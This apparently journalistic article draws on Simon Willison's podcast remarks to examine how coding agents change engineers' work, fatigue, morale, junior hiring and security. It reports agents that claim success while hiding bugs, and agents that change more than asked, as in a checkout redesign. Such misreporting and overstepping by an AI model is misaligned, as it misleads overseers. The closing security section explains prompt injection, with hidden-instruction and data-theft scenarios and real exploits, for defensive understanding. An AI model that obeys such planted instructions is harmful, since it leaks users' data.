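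So a marketing co-founder could help if they have an audience that already trusts them, but not much if they can only produce more text and free offers. Willison hasn't needed such a partner because he has been building an audience on his blog since 2002, which probably helps explain how Turpin found Battle Drones within a day.

### Months of use

Tests and documentation no longer set good software apart, so trust takes time to earn. In April, Willison told Rachitsky that he didn't believe in the Python libraries he could make in about an hour, even though their quality was probably good, because he hadn't used them. Above all, he wants other people to have used their own software for months.

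This standard is hard to fake, because an agent can write a thousand tests overnight but can't speed up six months of real use. It also favours established products. If buyers follow Willison's rule, even an excellent new product may wait a long time for its first serious customer, because it needs users before buyers will trust it.

Judging software by its record of use can also favor age over quality. Rick Brewster has worked for more than 20 years on Paint.NET, an image editor with about 700,000 lines of code. In September, Willison quoted him on a new 180,000-line component that Claude wrote so the program could run on Linux. Brewster can't review all of it, and he had to correct Claude's handling of memory and some bad design decisions. Paint.NET's long record of use shows little about whether the new component works.

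Willison applies the standard to his own work. In May, Claude produced an experimental way to run Datasette, his tool for exploring data, entirely in a web browser. He didn't release a finished version until November, when he felt he understood it well enough.

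## Supervising agents, and what it does to engineers

Understanding what an agent has built takes attention, and an engineer who runs several agents has to divide it among them. Suppose an engineer at an online bookshop starts the morning with four agents. One is fixing a bug that shows some refunds twice, another is adding a gift-wrapping option, a third is finding out why search is slow, and the fourth is updating an old code library.

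The engineer spends a quarter of an hour writing the instructions, because they have to define what counts as finished for each agent. Ten minutes later, the search agent asks whether results can be up to an hour out of date. This would make search much faster, but customers would sometimes order books that had just sold out, so the engineer has to choose. The refund agent then reports success and its tests pass, but the engineer reads the change and finds that it hides the second refund on the page while the system still records both. The gift-wrapping agent has finished too, but it has also redesigned the checkout without being asked. The library update has changed 60 files, and the engineer has to decide how many to read. The engineer also has to find new work for any agent that has finished.

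In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. From the drawings and recordings, they identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating "assets". Updating assets means turning advice the developer keeps repeating into reusable instructions, such as a rule to leave the checkout alone.

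The bookshop's problems are common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Also, 41% said agents often told them a job was complete when parts were missing or broken. How much independence people gave their agents depended much more on the person than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities, such as testing and planning, for only 2%.

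### "The job is management now"

This is the title of an entry in the episode's index. Like a manager, the engineer at the bookshop sets goals, assigns work, judges results that somebody else produced and decides what comes next. The engineer's day is also divided up more like a manager's. Programmers have traditionally protected uninterrupted blocks of two to four hours, because they needed that long to build a mental picture of the code and use it. In April, Willison said this had "changed completely" for him. He needs two minutes every now and then to tell an agent what to do next, and can do other things in between.

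But an agent answers in minutes. A manager who gives four people a week's work each may have to make four decisions a day, one for each person. If four agents each need a decision every 20 minutes, the engineer has to make 12 an hour. An interruption from a colleague may be less disruptive than it used to be, but the agents now interrupt the engineer often.

Agents also don't learn from their manager the way people do. A colleague who is corrected for redesigning the checkout will probably remember the next day, but an agent won't unless somebody writes the correction down and the agent's software includes it the next time.

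The comparison is weakest on responsibility. Managers often answer for work they don't fully understand, but somebody on the team usually understands it. When agents do the work, it's possible that nobody understands it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for such code, or for code that no longer felt like theirs.

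### Why faster work can be more tiring

Willison told Rachitsky in April that running four agents had worn him out by 11 a.m. and that using agents well took "every inch" of his 25 years of experience.

The index sums up this kind of problem as "it doesn't get easier, you just get faster", which adapts a line by the racing cyclist Greg LeMond. A fitter cyclist climbs the same hill in less time, but it hurts just as much. In programming, this is probably because routine work used to space out the hard decisions. Say a programmer's eight-hour day once contained one hour of difficult choices and seven of typing, looking things up and fixing small mistakes. Those seven hours were also a rest from deciding. If agents take over the routine work and the programmer fills the time with more projects, someone who starts at eight can make three days' worth of difficult choices by eleven.

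Programmers used to get a break while they waited for their code to compile. Rachitsky's show notes link to "Compiling", an xkcd comic in which two programmers sword-fight on office chairs and use compiling as their excuse. People waiting for an agent have the same excuse, but it is also tempting to start on another feature. Reece (2026), a blogger responding to Willison, suggests that they should probably stretch or read a book instead.

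The programmer Steve Yegge thinks four hours of work with agents is a realistic day, and says he has needed more sleep since he started working with them. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in February, Yegge imagines the only person at a company who uses AI. If that person works eight hours a day at ten times the normal speed, the employer gets all the extra value and the worker gets exhausted. If the worker stopped after four hours, the company would still get five times the normal output. But few people can openly work four-hour days, and it gets harder once colleagues use agents too.

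### What studies of workload find

Surveys support part of this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers rated ten supervision activities, and 63% found at least five of them very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). The paper connects this with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job.

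Yet 83% of the same developers said agents had reduced their workload, and 72% said their tasks took less mental effort. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and at least five very demanding activities. Both can be true if each task has become easier overall but the part left to the developer is harder. The answers don't suggest that most users are as worn out as Willison was. The survey also can't show whether supervising agents is more tiring than programming by hand, because the developers didn't rate their old activities on the same scale.

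The sample is a further reason for caution. The researchers recruited current users of agents, mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so people who gave up on agents because of the strain are missing. They also rejected nearly two-thirds of 583 submissions, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". Reasons for rejection included duplicate answers and implausible speed.

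Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to be less satisfied with their work. The correlation was a modest 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The demands of monitoring may make work less satisfying, but people who already dislike their jobs may also find everything about them more demanding.

Other studies don't settle whether the total mental load has gone up. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires from 44 practitioners at nine organisations. They found that AI had moved mental work towards giving context, checking and correcting, but could not determine whether it had increased or decreased overall. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites a study by Vella and Blincoe in which developers, surveyed over time, generally thought that AI assistants helped with their mental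 load.

People may be poor judges of their own effort, so Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, measured brain activity with scalp electrodes. Eleven university students each did two 20-minute sessions, one with a chatbot that suggested changes they could apply and one with an agent that edited the files itself. The researchers estimated mental load from the ratio of slow "theta" waves at the front of the head to faster "alpha" waves further back, which rises when working memory is busy. Load was no lower with the agent and, if anything, higher.

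They also measured how invested participants were in their work, from the balance of alpha waves between the left and right sides of the forehead. When participants used the agent, the balance stayed near neutral, even on their own projects. This second result is very fragile, because only five participants used the agent on their own project and the headset failed to record a usable signal for two of them, leaving three. Nobody ran more than one agent at a time, so the experiment doesn't test the situation that exhausts Willison.

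### AI mania

Many people find it hard to stop even when they are tired and should. Willison says he is now in a state of "AI mania". In a post on X that Rachitsky links to, he uses the term for getting "carried away building things that you don't even need".

One sign is lost sleep. In April, Willison described people who stay up an extra half hour to start more jobs because their agents could be working, and then wake at four in the morning. In February, he had noticed people losing sleep over "just one more prompt". An agent can work through the night, as Willison's did on Battle Drones, so leaving one idle can feel like a waste, especially to someone who has already paid for a monthly subscription.

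He also sees "an element of sort of gambling and addiction" in how people use the tools. He constantly gives AI tasks that he expects it to fail, because it occasionally succeeds. Slot machines also pay out unpredictably, which is one reason people keep playing them. A programmer, however, learns something about the model from a failure and gets a working program from a success, though perhaps not one that anyone needs.

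Others have described more alarming behaviour. The programmer Tom Dale, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, said that nearly every software engineer he had talked to was having some degree of mental health crisis. He mentioned "near-manic episodes" and compulsive use of agents. Chad Whitacre, who had spent years looking for ways to fund open-source software, tried Claude Code that winter to form an opinion of it. He worked on a side project for more than 12 hours a day for three days, felt intoxicated, and unsettled his family. In May he announced that he was leaving the technology industry to live offline.

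Compulsive use looks less common in the best available study than these stories suggest. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners about LLMs in general. It separated dependence, where a useful tool becomes part of the routine, from addiction, where people can't control their use and continue despite harm. Most participants described dependence. Reports resembling addiction were rarer and mostly concerned emotional attachment or trouble cutting down, with little sign of lost control.

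The survey aimed to describe the range of experiences, not to count how many people have each. So it neither confirms nor refutes Dale's impression, which came from one person's conversations in one week. Someone who loses sleep because of an agent for a month after a new model comes out might not mention it in a questionnaire about everyday work. A better test would record people's sleep and working hours before and after they start using agents.

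### Deep Blue

Other engineers have the opposite problem and can't see the point of building anything. In January 2026, on the podcast *Oxide and Friends*, Bryan Cantrill predicted that software engineers would become listless because AI could do everything, and that the feeling would get a name. His co-host Adam Leventhal suggested "deep blue", which refers to both sadness and the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

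Willison, who was a guest that day, gives Leventhal the main credit in a post tagged *deep-blue* (Willison, 2026). He defines the feeling as "psychological ennui leading into existential dread". He first felt it in early 2023, when he gave ChatGPT's Code Interpreter a file with hundreds of thousands of San Francisco police reports. With a couple of prompts, it did all the data cleaning and analysis that he had planned to build into Datasette over the next few years. He saw that this was a breakthrough for the journalists he wanted to help, but he also questioned his own purpose.

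People feel they have lost, among other things, the value of a skill that took them years to acquire. Programming paid well, required no expensive degree, and rewarded teenagers who spent their evenings with a computer. Jeremy Scheff's "obituary for programming", which Willison quoted in October, adds the pleasure of getting paid to solve logic puzzles and the power that came from doing work ordinary people couldn't. Programmers set the timeline and decided what was possible.

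Some engineers feel freed by the same change. Les Orchard, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted in March, explains this by a division between programmers who love the craft and those who mainly want to make things work. Both groups did the same job, so their motives didn't show until agents gave them a choice. For the second group, agents remove an obstacle. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, converted a difficult dataset for a friend for fun. He estimates that he would once have charged $350,000 for it.

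Orchard's account is persuasive, but the two groups overlap. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about a quarter of developers agreed both that agents had made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Willison's friends are an example of how that can happen. Several used agents to finish side projects that had waited 10 or 15 years, and then felt something like loss because they had nothing left to build.

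On the podcast, Willison offered reassurance that chess and Go players had been through the same thing and "come out stronger". Pal (2026) objects in *Deep Blue* that people still play chess against people and make their names by beating them, whereas most people see software as a utility. This is a good objection when it comes to jobs, because although programmers can still write code by hand for pleasure, as people play chess, employers have little reason to pay them for it.

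By September, Willison had a better argument. In a comment collected in *14 posts tagged “deep-blue”* (Willison, 2026), he wrote that many people, himself included, had been through this crisis and "come out the other side". They accept that turning an exact specification into decent code is no longer a rare skill, then notice how many other problems a software engineer has to solve. He adds that their experience lets them do far more with agents than a beginner can. That is encouraging for someone with 27 years of experience, but not for a beginner, whose prospects are a separate question.

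It is hard to know how common Deep Blue is. Clive Thompson interviewed more than 70 developers for *The New York Times Magazine* in March, and Willison describes them as generally optimistic. But one critic, an Apple engineer, spoke only anonymously to avoid trouble for criticising the company's embrace of AI. Willison takes this as a sign that companies may be keeping an unknown number of others quiet.

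### Mathematicians

The episode's index includes the claim "Mathematicians are having it worse". In May, an AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. In August, OpenAI published ten further advances, which brought on what Willison called "a collective burst of Deep Blue" among mathematicians online. On 6 October, the company released more than 700 solutions to open problems.

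One of these was a proof of Barnette's conjecture, a problem about networks that Jake Boggan had worked on, on and off, for 24 years. Boggan compared the news to hearing that a former girlfriend had died in a car crash. Mathematicians usually get credit for being first, so someone else's proof can make years of work unpublishable, whereas an engineer whose agent does a week's work in an hour still has software that somebody wants.

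The best evidence on how mathematicians feel is a survey by three MIT graduate students, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). It collected answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. When asked whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the last couple of months, 69.9% of the 266 who answered said it had gone down.

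This figure counts a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%, so it doesn't mean that 70% are planning to leave. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, misreports it in the headline as AI making 70% of graduate students think of quitting. The sample is also clearly biased, since the survey spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to fill it in. The three students call the survey "an informal temperature check" and warn against general statements about what mathematicians believe.

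The survey's timing may bias the results the other way. It ran from 17 September to 8 October, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release. It also came before Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about six weeks. Mathematicians may be gloomier now, though some may have got used to the idea, as Willison says engineers do.

Other answers support the comparison with engineers more directly. According to DeepTech, more than half of the mathematicians who used AI in their research did not enjoy it, and over three-quarters of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, and 72% said agents had made coding more enjoyable. The questions differ and neither sample is representative, but the gap is large, and both enjoyment figures come from people who use the tools. Of the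 181 mathematicians who described how they paid for a subscription, 62% used their own money, even though they may not like the tool.

The survey's written answers show how AI changes relations between colleagues. One research group had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI, and described its progress to a visiting student. The student then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. One respondent had published papers that were mostly write-ups of proofs found by AI. The papers were good for a CV, but the respondent wasn't proud of them.

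*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), by two members of the same MIT department, proposes that the profession care less about who proved something first and more about understanding, judgement and explanation. Departments would hire people for their talks and discussions as well as their papers. Much needs explaining, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of computer-checked code that no person yet understands.

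Like Willison's advice to engineers, this offers mathematicians a useful job, but perhaps not the one they wanted. One survey respondent enjoyed the "maximum AI" version of mathematics less than the work they were used to. They would rather not work that way, even if heavy AI use let them compete with colleagues, and might prefer to leave if the field went in that direction.

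## Which engineers are losing work

In April, Willison passed on a theory from engineering vice-presidents at the Thoughtworks meeting that mid-career engineers were in the most trouble. According to the theory, agents amplify the skills of very experienced engineers and solve many of the problems new engineers have when they join a company, so the people in between gain least. The available data favour his November guess that juniors may be worse off, but the data mostly cover hiring rather than job losses.

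### What each theory predicts

Suppose a company pays a new graduate $100,000 a year, an engineer with six years' experience $160,000, and an expert $250,000. The graduate used to need six months of help from colleagues to learn the codebase. If an agent can answer most of the graduate's questions, that may fall to six weeks, which makes the graduate a better hire. The expert can direct several agents and spot their mistakes. The engineer with six years' experience used to earn the extra $60,000 by working without help, but that is worth less if a graduate with an agent can do the same. On this theory, companies should keep hiring at both ends and cut back in the middle.

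The rival theory is that agents are taking over the work juniors do. Companies have traditionally given juniors small, clearly defined jobs, such as fixing a minor bug or adding tests, and agents are good at those. Agents are worse at the judgement that comes with experience, and someone with six years in the job already has a fair amount of it. If this theory is right, the youngest engineers should lose the most work, and the losses should shrink steadily with age.

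### What the payroll records show

The most detailed test is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample follows the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compares employment across the groups at each age.

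Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. This left 19% fewer young people in the exposed jobs than if those jobs had kept pace with the others. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The study also compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms with records going back to 2018. The table gives the difference in their employment growth, in percentage points.

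| Age | Difference | Difference after allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

The biggest falls are in the first row, the only one that differs clearly from zero. If the April theory were right, they would be somewhere in the middle rows.

These figures cover every kind of exposed job, from accountants to receptionists. For software developers alone, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated in July, shows large declines in employment at ages 22–25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth at older ages. According to a newsletter by Yesha Sivan, the first version of the study found that employment among the youngest developers had fallen 20% by July 2025. Someone who graduated at 22 and has worked for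 five years is 27, so employment has also fallen for engineers in early mid-career, but much less than for juniors.

Few of the missing juniors lost a job. Someone aged 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 by June 2026, so most people who started in the youngest group had aged out of it by the end. The group shrinks whenever companies hire fewer graduates, even if they lay nobody off. The hiring records fit this explanation. After 2022, young people became less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in exposed jobs as in others, while hiring of newcomers into exposed jobs fell behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs in California.

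There has been little effect on base pay. For a while, young developers' pay even grew somewhat faster than older developers', possibly because companies had mainly stopped hiring the lower-paid ones.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates make companies more reluctant to hire. The 18-point gap remains unchanged after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. But this is a weak test for software, because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

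Over-hiring during the pandemic explains only part of the fall. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs, compared with the least exposed, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, which leaves 17 that over-hiring doesn't explain. Excess hiring of programmers can't be the main cause, because leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the result. But this also weakens the case that coding agents are the cause, since they are unlikely to be keeping young people out of customer service.

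Controlling for education makes the most difference, halving the gap to 9 points. In a second sample of firms, the gap falls to 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jobs exposed to AI usually require degrees, and recent graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may threaten these jobs because it is good at what formal education teaches, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

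Remote work is another possible cause, since novices are harder to train at a distance. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that it accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to McKinsey Quarterly. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15.

The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points there, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), says the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Most developers work in other sectors, so the discrepancy may matter less for them.

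The timing is evidence against blaming coding agents for the shortfall, most of which came before they were dependable. The shortfall had already reached 15% by July 2025, four months before the models that Willison credits with making agents dependable. Over the next 11 months it grew to 19%, which is slightly over a third of a point a month, compared with nearly half a point before. It therefore did not grow faster after those models arrived. But companies plan graduate recruitment far ahead, so agents may not yet have had much effect on it.

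The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment growth for young workers was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much people in an occupation handed over. Young workers saw no such decline in occupations where people mostly collaborated with Claude, and workers over 40 did slightly better there. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. It also fits the part of the Thoughtworks theory about experts.

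### Openings and hiring

Six days before recording the episode with Willison, Rachitsky (2026) published *State of the tech job market*, which uses one dataset of openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide and another that tracks the careers of 124 million professionals. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the past year. There are now fewer openings than in March, when Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the product job market in early 2026*, called them the highest in years. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022.

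That peak makes the decline look worse than it is. The investment firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that hiring for all roles at the largest tech companies was 63% above its 2019 level at the 2022 peak and is now 25% below it, so more than two-thirds of the fall only reversed the boom. EMSNow's *Flatter, leaner, more technical* (2026), which draws on the same report, says engineering has held up better than nearly every other function at these companies. But it is harder than ever for new graduates to get hired.

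Rachitsky's two datasets also show opposite trends, with engineering openings up 44% since January 2024 and hiring down 17%. He concludes that great engineers are getting harder to hire. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention as a reason to be careful with job postings. The blogger Vivek Haldar similarly distinguishes postings, which show how many people companies are willing to hire, from payrolls, which show how many have jobs.

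Experienced engineers can struggle in this market too. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes an engineer and founder with eight years' experience who had not yet gotten a phone screening, and a staff engineer who felt that everyone with a good job was "holding onto it for dear life". If that is right, mid-career engineers who lose their jobs may be in serious trouble, but payroll totals would barely change because most of their peers are keeping their jobs. This is probably the best remaining argument for the April theory.

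Mid-career engineers could also keep their jobs but stop advancing. A study of 1.3 million mid-career professionals found that 24.2% had gone at least five years without a promotion or meaningful raise, according to CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall*. The average software developer in that position loses more than $43,000 over 15 years, Audacy reports. But the study covers 25 years, nearly all of them before coding agents, and its five-year threshold means a career that stalled in November 2025 won't count as stalled until November 2030.

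Some of the evidence on juniors is encouraging. In April, Willison pointed to Cloudflare, which was hiring 1,000 interns, and to Shopify. The previous November, *Tech jobs market 2025, part 3* (Orosz, 2025) had reported a "junior rebound" on recruitment platforms. But internships are temporary, and a company that hires many interns may offer few of them permanent jobs. The number of interns Cloudflare and Shopify kept on would be much better evidence than the number they recruited.

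Anthropic seems to be moving the other way. Newcomers' share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9% in a year, according to DoNews' *AI正在打断职场的“晋升天梯”* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the company's workforce report. Juniors also fell from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. In a fast-growing company, a smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer juniors. If the technical staff doubled from 100 to 200, for example, the number of juniors would rise from 21 to 28. Anthropic may be an early example of what happens when engineers have the best agents, or it may want people who need no training while it races its competitors.

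The broadest measure comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found, and the Burning Glass Institute. The report estimates that the US has 1.5 million, or 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than expected (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). If the 2005–2019 growth trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million of these jobs, but there are 31.9 million. A trend based on other years would give a different shortfall.

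The total number of white-collar jobs has also fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The researchers think companies never hired the missing workers, and they name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the first losses in the main office sectors to late 2022, which is too early for coding agents to have caused them.

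The report's figures on entry-level jobs show a smaller change. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June. If the average was 20% of postings, the share would have fallen to roughly 18.4–19.4%. Employers in these industries are still advertising for beginners, but total hiring can fall a long way without changing that share much, so the figures are compatible with the larger gap in the payroll data.

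### "Has any career been upended this quickly?"

Telephone operators are a good comparison for engineers, because operating was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when AT&T introduced mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves. The change was sudden within each city and eliminated most operators' jobs there, but it spread slowly across the country. AT&T converted only a little more than half of the network between 1920 and 1940.

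Newspaper typesetters lost their craft faster. Since 1886, they had used Linotype machines, which cast lines of type from molten metal. In 1974, the printers' union allowed the *New York Times* and the *New York Daily News* to bring in computers in return for lifetime job guarantees. The *Times* set its last pages in metal type in July 1978.

Engineers' daily work has changed faster than either of these. Willison stopped typing nearly all of his code within months. AT&T had to build and wire new exchanges, while an engineer can install a coding agent in minutes. But engineers' jobs have not disappeared nearly as fast. Companies still hire more than 100,000 software engineers a year in the US, and the number of older developers is growing.

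Feigenbaum and Gross found that the operators who already had jobs suffered most, and ten years later were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Young women who reached working age after the change found other jobs, mostly in offices and services. In software so far, by contrast, newcomers have suffered, while people who already have jobs have mostly kept them. Other work has not fully made up for this, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by 1.9% while employment in every older group grew.

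### Where later experts will come from

Junior engineers used to pay for part of their own training by doing routine work. Say a junior's first year costs a company $120,000, including the time colleagues spend helping, and produces routine work worth $90,000, so the company has invested $30,000 in a future engineer. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, the investment rises to $110,000. The company only recovers that money if the engineer stays, and a rival that trained nobody can afford to offer a higher salary. Each company may have good reason to stop hiring juniors, even if every company will need experienced engineers later.

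If that happens, the graduates companies did not hire in 2025 and 2026 will be missing from the middle of the profession in the early 2030s. Today's mid-career engineers could then be scarce and well paid, the opposite of what the April theory suggests. This assumes companies will still need many experts by then, which is uncertain because METR's time horizons are doubling every few months.

Allen Hutchison's work shows that experience still helps engineers catch mistakes that tests would miss. Hutchison builds software at Vycari, where two people and many agents have merged more than 2,600 pull requests. *The Questions Are the Job* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a small personal program that copies saved articles into a reading app. To avoid duplicates, the agent that wrote the program made it check everything already in the app, including the news feeds. The program worked through 103,819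 feed items without reaching the end. No test would have found the mistake. Hutchison noticed it by reading the logs and knowing roughly how many articles the account should contain.

Hutchison tells this story while answering a student who had just finished an internship at Google and asked what to get good at when agents write the code. Hutchison advises asking the questions an agent won't ask and reading its code to understand it, which Hutchison distinguishes from reviewing its style. Like Ewerlöf, Hutchison reads more closely where a mistake would do more harm. When an agent changes a page's styling, Hutchison only glances at the resulting page, but reads every line of changes to the core of the product.

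This is good advice, but hard for a beginner to follow. Hutchison knew that Vycari's codebase needed reorganising because it had "a shape I'd seen go wrong before". Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and mentors. In their data, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on it. Newcomers can't learn it from a textbook and have usually learned it in a junior job.

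Willison's advice in April was for mid-career engineers, but most of it applies to beginners too. He told them to "lean into this stuff" and use AI to learn new things and attempt more ambitious projects. He said that if they worry they aren't learning because the AI does the work, they should push back and think about how they use it. He also recommends that they invest in their own agency, the ability to decide what is worth doing, which he thinks AI can never have because it lacks human motivations.

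Employers increasingly expect newcomers to already know how to use AI tools. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a survey in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in autumn 2025. Greathouse doubts that technical familiarity will be enough for a whole career, and warns that companies may be reducing their supply of future managers if they automate junior tasks without replacing the learning those tasks provided.

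A beginner without a job can still get some of the missing practice by building a small program that other people rely on and keeping it running. An agent can write the program in an afternoon, but the beginner will have to find out why it fails or why users misunderstand it. After six months, they would also have the record of real use that Willison looks for when he judges other people's software.

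## Security: prompt injection and attacks by AI agents

Six months of ordinary use can show that a program works, but not that it can withstand an attack. Coding agents add to the problem because an attacker can target the agent as well as the code it writes. The main attack on agents is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI reads. Willison named it in 2022 and long thought nobody could solve it. On Lenny's Podcast, he predicted that it would cause a disaster. By November 2026, less than eight months later, he thought somebody might have solved it, according to Rachitsky's show notes.

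### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about a flower show, and the page includes a sentence telling any AI that reads it to talk like a pirate. The agent follows the sentence as if the user had typed it and writes the summary in pirate speech. This works without anyone breaking into the user's computer. *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues* (hiblick, 2026) uses the pirate instruction as an example and points out that an attacker could use the same method to ask for social security numbers.

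Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because an agent's harness adds every web page, email and error message to the conversation, and the model continues the whole text. Steve Gibson, who co-hosts the podcast *Security Now*, explains that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page all enter the model as a single stream of tokens (summarised in TWiT's *Can AI Ever Be Secure?*, 2026). Labels mark where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to respect them.

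Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. They can't do the same with an LLM, because it has no separate input for data.

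A coding agent couldn't do its job if developers told it to ignore all instructions in the material it reads. Users want it to follow installation guides and to run the fixes that error messages often include. The agent therefore has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's purpose, and attackers can write instructions that appear to.

### The lethal trifecta

Prompt injection can do more harm when an agent has more access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Say a small hotel uses an agent to answer its email. The agent can look up bookings, anyone can write to it, and it can reply. An attacker only needs to send an email that gets the agent to reply with the guest list.

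The hotel can prevent this theft by taking away any one of the three.

| What the hotel takes away | Why the theft fails | What the hotel loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data: the agent can't see bookings | It has no guest list to send | It can't answer questions about a guest's stay |
| Untrusted content: the agent reads only messages from staff | The attacker's email never reaches it | It can't answer guests at all |
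| The way out: the agent writes drafts and a person sends them | The guest list stays inside the hotel | Somebody has to read every draft carefully |

Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest part to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI did this in June with Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests ChatGPT can send to outside servers. Willison liked that ordinary software enforces the limits, so an attacker can't lift them with a prompt. He also thought the new mode suggested that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at elevated risk and made the product less useful.

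Software rules can have gaps too. Claude's chat app can open only web addresses that the user has typed or that its own search has returned, so a malicious page can't make it send private data to an address the attacker chose. In July, Willison described how Ayush Paul had found an exception to this rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. A gap like this is much easier to repair than a model's judgement, because once the rule has changed, an attacker can't get around it by rewording the request.

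The trifecta describes data theft, but agents can also do damage without sending any data out. An attacker could get the hotel's agent to cancel every booking in August. In June, Willison wrote about hackers who took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. He thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, since the hackers had simply asked. Meta had let the bot handle the entire account recovery process, including deciding what counted as proof of identity.

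### Why 97% is a failing grade

In April, Willison accepted that models were getting better at spotting injections. A summary of the Lenny's Newsletter episode quotes him telling Rachitsky that companies would report something like a rise in detection from 70% to 85% in every new system card, the safety report they publish with each new model. He didn't think that was nearly enough. In his list of the episode's chapters, one is titled "Why 97% effectiveness is a failing grade".

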